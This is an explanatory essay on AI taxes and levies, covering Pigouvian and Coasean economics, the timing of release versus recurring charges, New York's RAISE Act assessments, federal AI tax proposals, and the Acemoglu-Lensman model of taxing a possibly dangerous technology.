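# Taxes and levies on AI systems: when to charge them and how to design them to deter risky deployment

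## What is a levy on an AI system, and how could it discourage a risky release?

A levy on an AI system is a compulsory payment that a company owes to a public body because it trains, releases or runs the system. A statute may call the payment a tax, a fee or an assessment. Governments impose levies for several reasons, including deterrence. A company that must pay for the danger its system creates for other people has a reason to make the system safer, offer it to fewer users, or keep it off the market. This reasoning comes from the economics of pollution, and much of it is about a century old.

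### Harm that the developer does not pay for

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the standard example of a factory owner who weighs the costs and profits of production but leaves out the neighbours' health bills and the tourists who stay away. Because the owner's costs are lower than the total costs, the factory produces too much.

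In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) find the same structure in AI. When a developer releases a model that makes cyberattacks cheaper, the victims bear the losses and pay for stronger defences, while the developer keeps the income. The developer likewise doesn't count catastrophic risks, such as a loss of human control over AI or its use to build a biological weapon, among its costs when it decides what to release and how far to scale up.

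In a competitive market, a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the commercial cost alone, while the benefit goes to society at large, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. Some developers have voluntarily published frameworks that promise extra safeguards or a halt when a model crosses a danger threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain and cites a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments.

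Suppose a developer expects a new system to earn $100 million and to cost $60 million to build and run. If customers value the system at exactly what they pay, its total benefit is also $100 million. But there is a 1% chance that criminals will use it for an attack that costs outsiders $9 billion, so the expected harm (its probability multiplied by its size) is $90 million. This brings the total cost to $150 million, and society loses $50 million on average. The developer doesn't pay for the harm, so it expects a $40 million profit and releases the system.

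Now let the government charge $90 million for the release. The developer faces a loss of $50 million and holds the system back. If the chance of an attack were only 0.1%, the expected harm and the charge would both be $9 million, and the developer would pay, release the system and keep $31 million. (The payment itself is no loss to society, because the government receives what the developer gives up.)

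### Pigou's tax and its marginal condition

A tax that works this way is called a corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he described the "uncharged disservices" that one person's business does to third parties, such as when rabbits from a game preserve overrun the neighbour's fields or motor cars wear out public roads. The buyer and seller cannot fix this by rewriting their contract, because the injured person is not a party to it, but the state can fix it with a tax. Pigou's examples differ in when the charge applies. One, suggested by the economist Alfred Marshall, would have anyone who builds a house in a crowded district contribute to free playgrounds. Another is the British petrol duty, which motorists pay for as long as they drive.

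How high should the tax be? If pollution does $100 of harm per unit, the polluter should pay $100 per unit, write Masur and Posner (2015), in *Toward a Pigouvian State*. The general rule concerns the margin, that is, the effect of one more unit. Let x be the amount of some activity, such as the number of tasks an AI system performs. Let B(x) be the benefit, C(x) the developer's own cost and H(x) the expected harm to others, and let a prime mark the change that one more unit brings. Society does best at the level x* where

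B′(x*) = C′(x*) + H′(x*).

A developer that pays a charge t on each unit, and whose income reflects the benefit, stops where B′(x) = C′(x) + t. This is the best level for society, x*, when t equals H′(x*), the marginal external harm at that level. Average harm would be the wrong basis for the charge if later users add more danger than earlier ones. For a yes-or-no decision, such as the release in the example, the unit is the whole release, so the right charge is its total expected harm.

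Masur and Posner see a practical advantage in this rule because a regulator that sets a tax needs to know only the harm, while one that orders a particular safeguard has to know both what the safeguard costs and what harm it prevents. Even the harm is hard to estimate for AI. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophic risks inherently speculative.

They also note a common complaint that a company may treat the tax as a fee and carry on. In the example, the developer of the 0.1% system does this, and it should, because the system's benefit exceeds its full cost. The complaint is reasonable when the charge is less than the harm, as with American petrol taxes, which Masur and Posner judge much too low to cover the social cost of driving.

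### Why a flat fee does not reward care

So far the developer could only release the system or hold it back. Suppose it can also spend $20 million on safety work that cuts the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1%. Releasing the safer version would leave society $11 million better off ($100 million of benefit, less $80 million of costs and $9 million of expected harm). Whether the developer does the work depends on how the government sets the charge.

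| Charge | Profit if released as it is | Profit if released after safety work | Developer's best choice | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | $20m | Release as it is | –$50m |
| Equal to expected harm ($90m or $9m) | –$50m | $11m | Do the work, then release | $11m |
| Flat $90m | –$50m | –$70m | Hold back | $0 |
| Flat $30m | $10m | –$10m | Release as it is | –$50m |

The flat $90 million fee prevents both the dangerous release and the safe one, while the flat $30 million fee raises money without changing what the developer does. No flat fee gives the developer a financial reason to do the safety work, because the fee is the same whether or not the work is done.

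*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) proves that a tax on the amount of activity gives a company no reason to take precautions. For example, a shipping company might pay a tax t on each unit of oil it carries and choose how much to spend per unit, e, on precautions such as crew training, a pilot boat or sonar. If carrying x units brings it a benefit of B(x), it chooses x and e to maximise B(x) − (t + e)x. Precautions only add to its costs, so it sets e at zero. The government's best option is then to set t equal to the harm per unit of oil carried without precautions. The company carries the right amount of oil for ships that dangerous, but the ships remain more dangerous than they should be.

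A tax may not account for a company's precautions, either because the state cannot easily verify them or because the company chooses them after the tax is set. Both reasons apply to AI. Outsiders have trouble judging how well safety training has worked, and a developer can tighten or loosen its filters and monitoring long after release. When companies differ in how much harm they cause, a uniform rate adds another problem. In Shavell's model, the best uniform tax equals the average harm per unit, which restrains the safest operators too much and the most dangerous too little. To reward care, a levy has to vary with some credible measure of the danger that remains after precautions.

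### Could the parties bargain instead?

The classic objection to Pigou is that the tax may be unnecessary. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. The third steer in the herd destroys $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two steers, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. Either way the steer costs him $3, so the herd ends up the same size. If bargaining is free, the parties reach the best outcome without a tax.

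Coase added that harm is reciprocal, since protecting the farmer hurts the rancher, and that the injured party may be able to avoid the damage more cheaply. This part of the objection applies to AI too, because a tax that stopped a model would be wasteful if hospitals could patch their software for less than it would cost to delay the model. Masur and Posner answer that a government can decline to tax a harm if it finds that the victims are better placed to avoid it.

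This kind of bargaining would work badly for AI. Helbling explains that it requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information, and it is hard to make a deal with a polluter whose precautions nobody can verify. The number of victims is an even bigger problem, because thousands or millions of people would have to find one another, agree on an offer and appoint an agent. Where the law is on their side, a lawsuit usually costs each of them more than their share of the damages. Coase conceded much of this. He thought that government regulation might well do better than the market for factory smoke, which affects a great many people.

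The people whom a powerful AI system endangers are more scattered than a factory's neighbours. Many are not the developer's customers, many live in other countries, and Faivre and Cen include future generations, who cannot negotiate at all. Technology might make negotiation cheaper. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper on jobs rather than safety, considers giving every worker an AI agent to bargain for severance pay. It concludes that bargaining would fail even if negotiation cost nothing, because each firm would still gain by automating beyond the level that is best for the firms as a group. Developers in a race may have a similar incentive, though the model does not cover them.

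### The points at which a government can take the money

A developer trains a model, often uses it internally, releases it, and then runs it for customers until withdrawing it. A government can charge a levy at any of these stages, or wait until harm occurs.

A charge on training would probably be based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. It affects the decision to build the model at all, and it suits harms that arise from the mere existence of a large model. It cannot easily reflect dangers that nobody discovers until the model is finished. Faivre and Cen warn that a levy on every form of training would discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs. Such a levy could also discourage safety work, which often consists of additional training.

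A levy can easily miss a company's internal use of AI. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies bill for the use of language models, reaches customers' use but not most of the work that went into the model. Faivre and Cen expect such a tax to push some firms towards building AI in-house. A tax on purchases of data-centre time has a similar gap, because a large company can avoid it by building its own data centres. Closing the gap requires charging for all use, including a company's use of its own machines.

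A release charge is a levy that the developer pays once, when it first makes a system available. It acts directly on the decision to release, but if the sum is fixed, it does not affect how widely the developer then sells the system. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives the equivalent result for the prices that a model provider charges its business customers. A fee per token makes them use the model less, while a flat subscription leaves their output unchanged. The paper compares these fees to a tax per unit and a lump-sum tax. It models everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

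It can be hard to say when a system has been released. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group before any wider deployment. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) treats such a limited release as a way to learn about a system's risks. In the paper's model, harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users, and a developer that does not bear all of that harm makes a choice between a trial and a full release that is wrong for society. A law that imposes a charge on release would have to state whether a trial triggers it.

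A recurring charge falls on each period or unit of use. Companies may pass it on in higher prices, but it still serves its purpose because higher prices reduce use. A levy on the product alone does not account for the amount of use. The American tax on cars with high fuel consumption, for example, does not depend on how far they are driven. As Masur and Posner point out, somebody who drives an efficient car 20,000 miles a year does far more environmental harm than somebody who drives an inefficient one 2,000 miles. Some of the danger from AI, however, does not depend on how much a system is used. Once a developer has made a powerful model without safeguards freely available, it cannot undo the release. This is release risk, while running risk builds up in each period of use and stops when use stops.

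Payment after harm takes the form of damages, often with insurance behind them, or of a tax on harm that has actually happened.

Whenever the levy is charged, the law also has to say who pays it. In Tsoy's model, the company that supplies the underlying AI model may spend too little on safety because the firms that build products on it keep part of the gain from that spending. A levy on only those firms would influence the supplier indirectly, by changing how much the firms are willing to pay for a safer model.

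### Three purposes of a levy

Faivre and Cen list three purposes for a levy: deterring harm, redistributing AI's gains and costs, and paying for public oversight. A single levy can serve more than one purpose, but each calls for a different tax base (the quantity on which the government charges) and a different rate. A levy meant to deter harm needs a base that tracks the harm and that the company can still reduce, and a rate close to the marginal harm. A levy for redistribution can fall on profits from any source. A levy for oversight only needs to cover the regulator's costs.

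In the example, a 30% tax on profit would take $12 million of the developer's $40 million, but the dangerous release would still be profitable, as it would be at any rate below 100%. An oversight fee would do little more to deter it. For the 2026 fiscal year, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that Faivre and Cen give as an example of oversight in need of steadier funding. If the developer alone had to pay that sum, it would still keep $30 million. Such a fee could, however, reduce danger by paying for inspectors.

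A levy that deters well can raise little money. The levy on expected harm would bring in $90 million from the dangerous version, but only $9 million once the developer has done the safety work, and nothing if the developer does not release the system. A government that had promised the $90 million to displaced workers would then have to find most or all of it elsewhere.

A levy's stated purpose is therefore a weak guide to its effect. American levies on coal mining and blank recording media both address harms to third parties, but Masur and Posner found no indication that Congress had calculated those harms when it set the rates. Most of the AI levies now under discussion are meant to raise revenue or address job losses. One example is Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public wealth fund.

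## Which levies on AI exist or are proposed, and do any of them price danger?

At least two American states have approved new levies on the AI industry. From 1 January 2027 New York will charge the largest developers for the cost of supervising them, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity data centres use. The federal levies are still bills and proposals. None of the four levies in the table would charge a developer less because its system was safer.

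| Levy | Status | Timing | Tax base | Main purpose | What would lower the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act assessments | Law, in force 1 January 2027 | Recurring | The regulator's costs | Oversight | A cheaper regulator, or more developers to share the cost |
| Virginia's data-centre tax | Lawmakers approved it in 2026 | Recurring | Electricity | Revenue and local costs | Less electricity |
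| Senator Sanders's stock tax | Bill, June 2026 | Once, then on new share issues | Half of a company's stock | Public ownership and cash payments | Receipts below $200 million a year |
| Representative Casar's tax | Bill | Recurring | Certain uses of AI | Help for displaced workers | Less use, or fewer job cuts |

### New York charges for supervision

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the only one of the four written to address catastrophes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, gives the example of a model that provides expert help with a biological weapon.

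The charge applies to what the law calls large frontier developers. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026), these are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had gross revenue above $500 million in the last calendar year. They may not build, deploy or run such a model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the state's Department of Financial Services to collect "pro rata shares" to cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. The department will set the fees, and could presumably base them on revenue or the number of models, or split the cost equally.

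The developer must pay to operate, but it pays as a company and not for each model it releases, so a second release need not change its bill. The payment helps to cover costs that recur for as long as the office exists.

Suppose supervision costs $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, paying $2 million each. If one of them does the safety work from the earlier example and cuts its system's expected harm from $90 million to $9 million, it still pays $2 million. If it instead releases a system so dangerous that the department has to spend another $500,000 on inspectors, its bill rises by only $100,000, and its four competitors pay the other $400,000.

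The 10²⁶ threshold is a crude test of danger because it picks out the models trained with the most computation, but it only helps decide who pays. The revenue threshold has little to do with danger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an earlier version of the act used compute to decide which developers counted as large, and that lawmakers replaced that test with the $500 million revenue threshold. A company with $400 million of revenue therefore pays nothing towards supervision, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger rival's, though it still has to report safety incidents.

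### Stock, jobs and electricity

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is the largest proposal by far. It would require any AI company with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year to give the federal government half of its stock, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The company would issue new shares, so one with 100 million shares would create another 100 million for the Treasury. This is largely a one-time tax, but the government could also tax later share issues to keep its stake at half. The bill defines AI companies broadly enough to include Nvidia, Dell and Tesla.

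Each year the fund would pay out 5% of the average value of its stock. Sanders expects it to hold about $7 trillion, so it would pay out $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each person in the United States. Reason's headline mistakenly gives the $1,000 as a monthly payment. Reason also objects that the tax would lower the valuations behind the $7 trillion estimate.

Like a tax on profit, the stock tax would leave the dangerous release in the earlier example worthwhile for private shareholders. But public ownership could affect the decision, because a commission of seven presidential appointees would vote the government's shares and place representatives on each company's board in proportion to the government's stake. Those representatives would oppose the release if they counted the $90 million of expected harm. They would also have a reason to ignore that harm, because annual payments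 to the public would depend on the value of these companies.

The idea comes from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed a tax payable in the stock of AI companies. LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* presents the Sanders bill as a step towards reducing AI's risks, in part because the public would gain a say in the companies. That may be right, but the benefit would come from the commission's votes and depend on how it used them.

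Representative Greg Casar's narrower AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts", in the words of its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs, and spend the money on workers who lose out because of AI. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* contrasts this with the Sanders bill, which would mainly send money directly to the public. A tax tied to job cuts could charge more for a harmless system that replaces many clerks than for one that helps criminals hack hospitals but replaces nobody.

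The taxes on data centres come closer to Pigou's idea. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax with attention to that energy use. In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax alongside limits on tax benefits for new data centres, to help the communities and workers most affected. When data centres drive up their neighbours' electricity bills, a tax on electricity puts a price on an external harm. But the tax on a kilowatt-hour is the same whether a model uses it to help with homework or to look for flaws in a hospital's software, and the developer also pays it on electricity used in safety tests.

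Two other plans are mainly meant to share the gains from AI. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology firms for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. In a 2026 policy paper, OpenAI revived an idea from its chief executive, Sam Altman, for an American Equity Fund that would distribute the gains from owning AI capital.

### Catastrophic risk in the surveys of AI taxes

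*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, also includes no charge on the chance that a model causes an accident or helps an attacker. Ten of its taxes fall on data centres and ten on AI companies and their products. The other 14 cover chips, data, automation and the general tax system. Some items on the list, such as a tax on data-centre emissions, would charge for a physical harm. Ramzanali wants taxes to serve aims beyond raising revenue, such as discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, making data centres pay for their effects on communities, and checking corporate power.

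The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank, has a category for taxes on AI's specific harms, but its examples are job losses, AI usage and data centres' energy use. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, do include global security among the worries behind the current proposals, but they complain that the debate turned to which tax to use before anyone had settled what the tax was for. In October 2026, Patel and Aparna Mathur surveyed the subject for the Brookings Institution in *Taxing artificial intelligence: What's on the table, and what's at stake*.

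Faivre and Cen take the idea of taxing catastrophic risk more seriously. They argue that the risk harms society even if no catastrophe happens, because people live with the fear and spend money on precautions. For the risks from very large models, including biological risks, they suggest taxes on excess or windfall profits, which would fall on the companies that gain most from building at that scale. They concede that such a tax would not distinguish between good and bad uses, or price any particular harm at the margin.

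A windfall tax, which falls on unusually high profits, would also collect nothing from an unprofitable developer, however dangerous its next release. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

### The nearest thing to a price on danger

The best counterexample is a discount for safer systems. Faivre and Cen describe a design in which a company pays less tax, or none, if it shows that its system does well on specified benchmarks, such as safety benchmarks. In the earlier example, a flat $30 million charge left the developer better off releasing the dangerous version. If the government takes $25 million off that charge for any system that passes a safety test, the developer will do the $20 million of safety work, because it then makes $15 million rather than the $10 million it would make by skipping the work.

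This depends on the test. If the developer can pass by spending $2 million on training its model for the test questions, it will make $33 million without the system becoming any safer. Faivre and Cen warn more generally that a company may satisfy the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk. This design is still only a sketch in an academic paper, but it is the only one of these designs that would reward care directly.

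A tax on compute would at least rise with something regulators already associate with danger. The EU's AI Act uses computation above a threshold as a sign that a model may pose systemic risks, according to National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* But such a tax is currently attracting interest for other reasons. The economist Simon Johnson, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), considers it a sensible way to "slow down automation".

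Fines are another possible way to price danger. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would make these amounts daily, so a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. That happens to equal the expected harm in the example, but the fine would grow with the length of the violation, not with the danger. A developer could also avoid fines for breaking its framework by writing an undemanding one and following it.

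The same bill's audits could be more useful to a future levy than its fines. The bill would require outside safety audits every year, and StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the auditors as state-licensed. If these audits produced a credible rating of each system's remaining danger, the state could base the charge on that rating.

### Arguments against AI taxes

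Much of the opposition concerns taxes that are not meant to deter danger. The Cato Institute disputes the whole account that AI is worsening workers' losses by shifting income to capital. If it is right, that weakens the case for Casar's bill but not for charging a developer for cyberattacks. City Journal's *Elizabeth Warren’s AI Tax Mistake* (2026) argues that governments should encourage the spread of AI and not tax the infrastructure that makes it useful. That objection is fair against taxes on electricity or compute, which fall on safe and dangerous uses alike, but weaker against a charge that shrinks as a system becomes safer.

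In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, Muresianu urges policymakers not to base taxes on "outlandish AI technology scenarios". This advice is more persuasive for catastrophic risks, where setting a levy means putting a number on events that have never happened, than for more familiar dangers such as cyberattacks, where past losses give some guide.

Others doubt that legislators can define what they want to tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum asks, "What counts as one robot?" Faivre and Cen share this doubt and say companies will restructure to fall just outside any definition. New York prevents one such restructuring by counting affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so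 a large developer cannot escape the assessment by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

Faivre and Cen's political objection, that AI companies can press for narrow definitions and generous exemptions, is harder to answer. The companies have money and technical expertise, while the people a tax is meant to help are scattered. A levy that varies with danger may be especially vulnerable to this lobbying, because every safety discount needs a technical standard, which the industry will understand better than legislators do. A company might also just pay the tax and carry on. Faivre and Cen consider this risk most serious where money cannot undo the harm, and unsafe AI development is one of their examples.

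But they also see some practical advantages to taxes. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit, and Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, whereas other AI laws might need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

### How a fee for the regulator can still lower the risk

New York's assessments fund an office that might prevent a dangerous release, but they do not themselves deter one. Faivre and Cen cite a precedent in tobacco, where fees on the regulated companies pay part of the cost of federal oversight.

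One way the money could work is by making penalties more likely. Suppose the developer's published framework promises the $20 million of safety work, and let q be the chance that inspectors notice if it skips the work and F the fine that follows. Looking only at the money, the developer keeps its promise if

q × F > $20 million.

More inspectors raise q, the chance of detection. Under the present act, the fine F is at most $1 million for a first violation, so even certain detection would not be enough to make the developer do the work. Under RAISE Act 2.0, a first violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, and the developer would do the work if q were above two-thirds. For a repeat violation, at $90 million, a 23% chance of detection would be enough. The developer owes the same levy whatever it decides, so the incentive comes from the fine, which the levy makes credible by paying for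 inspectors.

An office can also reduce harm without changing developers' profits or choices. Developers must report serious safety incidents to it within 72 hours, and it may pass the reports to other government bodies. If a warning reaches hospitals in time for them to patch their software, the expected loss falls. If such warnings prevented a tenth of the $90 million expected harm, they would save $9 million, nearly the $10 million cost of the imaginary office above.

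The levy covers only the cost of administering the act. New York's new centre for testing AI systems, at Binghamton University, is funded separately with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, which Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies as a possible weakness. The office funded by the levy should get somewhat more information, because large developers must send it quarterly summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

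## When does it not matter whether the charge comes at release or during use?

The timing of a charge makes no difference when a developer can choose only the release date. Recurring payments then work like instalments on a release charge, and a short formula converts one into the other. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) mention this equivalence in a footnote to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which models how a government should tax a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The model also gives the right size of the charge and how it should change over time.

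### A technology that may lead to disaster

The model economy has many sectors, each with a firm that uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, so firms that stay with the old one give up more output every year. But the new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping with cyberattacks. Acemoglu and Lensman call that outcome a disaster. Once it happens, every sector that uses the new technology does damage until it stops. Firms go back to the old technology if they can, but some cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

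The taxpayer here is the firm that adopts the technology, whereas most levies in this debate would fall on its developer. But the developer's decision to release a system for some use is similar, because the developer also starts earning at once and exposes other people to a danger that it may not be able to reverse.

Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance and assume that a disaster, if there is one, arrives after 20 years on average. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 contain a disaster, and in about eight of those it strikes within the first ten years. If ten years pass without one, 12 of the remaining 92 futures contain a disaster, so the chance has fallen to 13%.

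This gives society a reason to wait. A sector should switch to the new technology once a year's extra output is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster in that year, including all later damage if the sector can't switch back. The sectors that could do the least damage should switch first. Others should follow as the chance of disaster falls and the technology's productivity advantage grows. Adoption should therefore be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up later.

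In the paper's numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and half of the sectors using the new one cannot switch back after a disaster. The yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, because they assume damage grows in step with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a few years' delay is small by comparison. The result depends heavily on the assumption about damage. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), they hold the damage fixed instead and find that faster growth speeds up the best adoption path, and that adoption is much quicker overall. They argue that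 many of AI's dangers do grow with its capabilities, which seems right for cyberattacks.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% starting chance is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because it is meant to include lesser misuses too. Both technologies also start at the same quality, and at the slower growth rate the new one is only 6% better after ten years, so little is lost by waiting. A technology that was already far ahead would justify switching sooner.

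The case for waiting also depends on society learning about the danger as time passes, but Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms may come to light only when people use the technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does 4 of damage in each. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But if full use reveals whether it is harmful, society can keep it if it is safe and withdraw it if it is not. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second period is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 on average, which outweighs the first-period loss. If nobody could withdraw the technology after the first period, full use would lose 0.38 on average over the two periods.

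Acemoglu and Lensman answer that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they leave the study of learning from use to later work. If Gans is right about a particular danger, an early release gives everyone else useful information, and the best charge is lower than one based on the harm alone.

### The optimal recurring charge

Firms switch too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. The government can correct this with a yearly charge on each sector that uses the new technology before a disaster:

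τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g).

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not then go back. Their product is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot go back. The yearly damage to society is δ and the part the firm bears is γ, both measured as multiples of Q, the quality of the new technology. (In the numerical example, Q is also the yearly output of a sector that uses it.) The yearly discount rate is ρ, and the growth rate of the new technology is g. Dividing by ρ − g converts damage that grows every year into a single present value.

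Take a sector where δ is 4 and γ is 2, so that the firm ignores half the damage. With μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster is 0.5%. With ρ = 0.04 and g = 0.026, the charge is

0.005 × 2/0.014 = 0.71,

or about 71% of the sector's output. At g = 0.038, it is 0.005 × 2/0.002 = 5, or five times the sector's output.

No firm would pay either amount, so the charge works as a ban at first, but it stops being one as the quiet years pass. At the slower growth rate, the paper's parameters imply that the charge would delay the firm's switch from about year 29 to about year 40, which is also the best date for society. By then the charge has fallen to about 12% of output.

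The jump from 71% to 500% shows how sensitive the formula is to the growth rate. The two growth rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points, but the higher one is close to the discount rate, which makes the present value of the damage very large. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year. At the top of that range, the growth rate g would exceed the discount rate ρ, and the formula would give no finite answer. A government could not use it to set a real levy without first determining how long the damage would keep growing.

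In money terms, the charge changes at a yearly rate of g − λ(1 − μ). Growth raises it because there is more to damage, while each year without a disaster lowers it. In the example, the charge falls by 1.4% a year at first and eventually approaches zero, as it always does when λ is greater than g. If a disaster would take 50 years on average to occur, λ would be only 0.02. A year without a disaster would then be weak evidence of safety, and the charge would rise by 1% a year at first and keep rising.

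### Why one rate for every use can fail

The charge differs between sectors because δ, γ and η vary by sector. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that a government may not have enough information to set a separate rate for each one. A single rate can still work if the firms that endanger others most also have the most to lose. The government then keeps adjusting that rate to suit the next sector to switch.

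But a single rate cannot change the order in which sectors switch. When sectors differ only in the damage they could do, those whose firms would bear the least of it themselves always switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Suppose it does damage of 5, of which the platforms bear 1, while another sector does damage of 2 and bears all of it. The second sector needs no charge, but any common charge high enough to keep the platforms out also keeps the second sector out. If the order is wrong throughout the economy, the best single rate keeps every sector out until a certain date and then lets them all in at once.

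The paper proposes what it calls a regulatory sandbox, a term that more often means a supervised trial. Sectors whose possible damage is below a threshold may use the new technology freely, and the rest may not use it until a set date. Unlike a charge at a single rate, this temporary ban can hold back the most dangerous uses while letting the safer ones go ahead. When firms ignore part of the damage, some sandbox design always does better than no regulation, and combining a sandbox with a tax generally does better than using either alone.

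A sandbox still requires the government to know which uses are the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because the EU's AI Act already classifies some uses as high-risk, such as running critical infrastructure. Sorting uses into two groups is easier than estimating δ and γ for each one.

### A temporary tax for displaced workers

A tax on new technology can also be temporary for reasons unrelated to danger. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study workers whose jobs are taken over by a new technology and who eventually find better-paid work, but slowly. They estimate that only 2.7% of workers in automated routine jobs moved to other kinds of work each year, and that the incomes of those affected fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. A tax on automation keeps wages in the affected jobs higher while people are still in them. The best tax on automating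 routine jobs would have been 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995. In the fastest phase-out the paper considers, it would have fallen to 1% by 2020. The best tax reaches zero in the long run, when all the affected workers have moved to other work.

Both taxes fall over time, but a government would need different evidence to know when to cut each one. It would watch for signs of harm before cutting the charge on danger, and count the workers who had found other jobs before cutting the tax on automation.

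The two papers also disagree about speed. Once Lehr and Restrepo's tax is in place, faster technological progress always makes society better off, because the tax already provides any benefit a slowdown would and also raises money. If the government could pay displaced workers directly, Lehr and Restrepo would want no tax. But paying victims directly would not prevent dangerous releases, because a developer that does not fund the payments still has no reason to hold back a risky system.

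In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the timing of the charge does not matter because equipment wears out fully after one use, so a tax on buying it is also a tax on using it. AI systems stay in use after release, so a charge at release and a charge during use are different payments.

### Converting one charge into the other

Acemoglu and Lensman state the equivalence without a proof, and the derivation that follows is not theirs. Suppose a developer could release a system today and pay a release charge of A. If it waits, it keeps the money for longer, which is worth ρA a year. There is also a chance, at a yearly rate of μλ, that the disaster arrives while it waits. The developer would then never release the system or pay the charge, and this possibility is worth another μλA a year. But the charge may also rise in the meantime, at a yearly rate of A′. Altogether, waiting saves the developer

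(ρ + μλ)A − A′

a year. Under a recurring charge τ, waiting for a year saves that year's payment and nothing else, because the later payments are the same either way. The two charges therefore lead to the same release date if, at every moment,

τ = (ρ + μλ)A − A′.

*The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* sets out a formula of the same form, which economists use for the yearly cost of a machine. The rent on a machine has to cover the interest on its price plus its wear and tear, minus any rise in the price. In the levy formula, the release charge replaces the price, and the chance of a disaster replaces wear and tear.

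With ρ at 0.04 and μλ held at 0.01, a constant release charge of 20 matches a recurring charge of 1 a year. If the release charge starts at 20 and falls by 1 a year, it delays release as much as a recurring charge of 2 a year, because waiting also lowers the charge. If it rises by 1 a year, the developer saves nothing by waiting, so the charge doesn't affect the release date. It can still stop the release of a system that would earn less than 20 over its lifetime.

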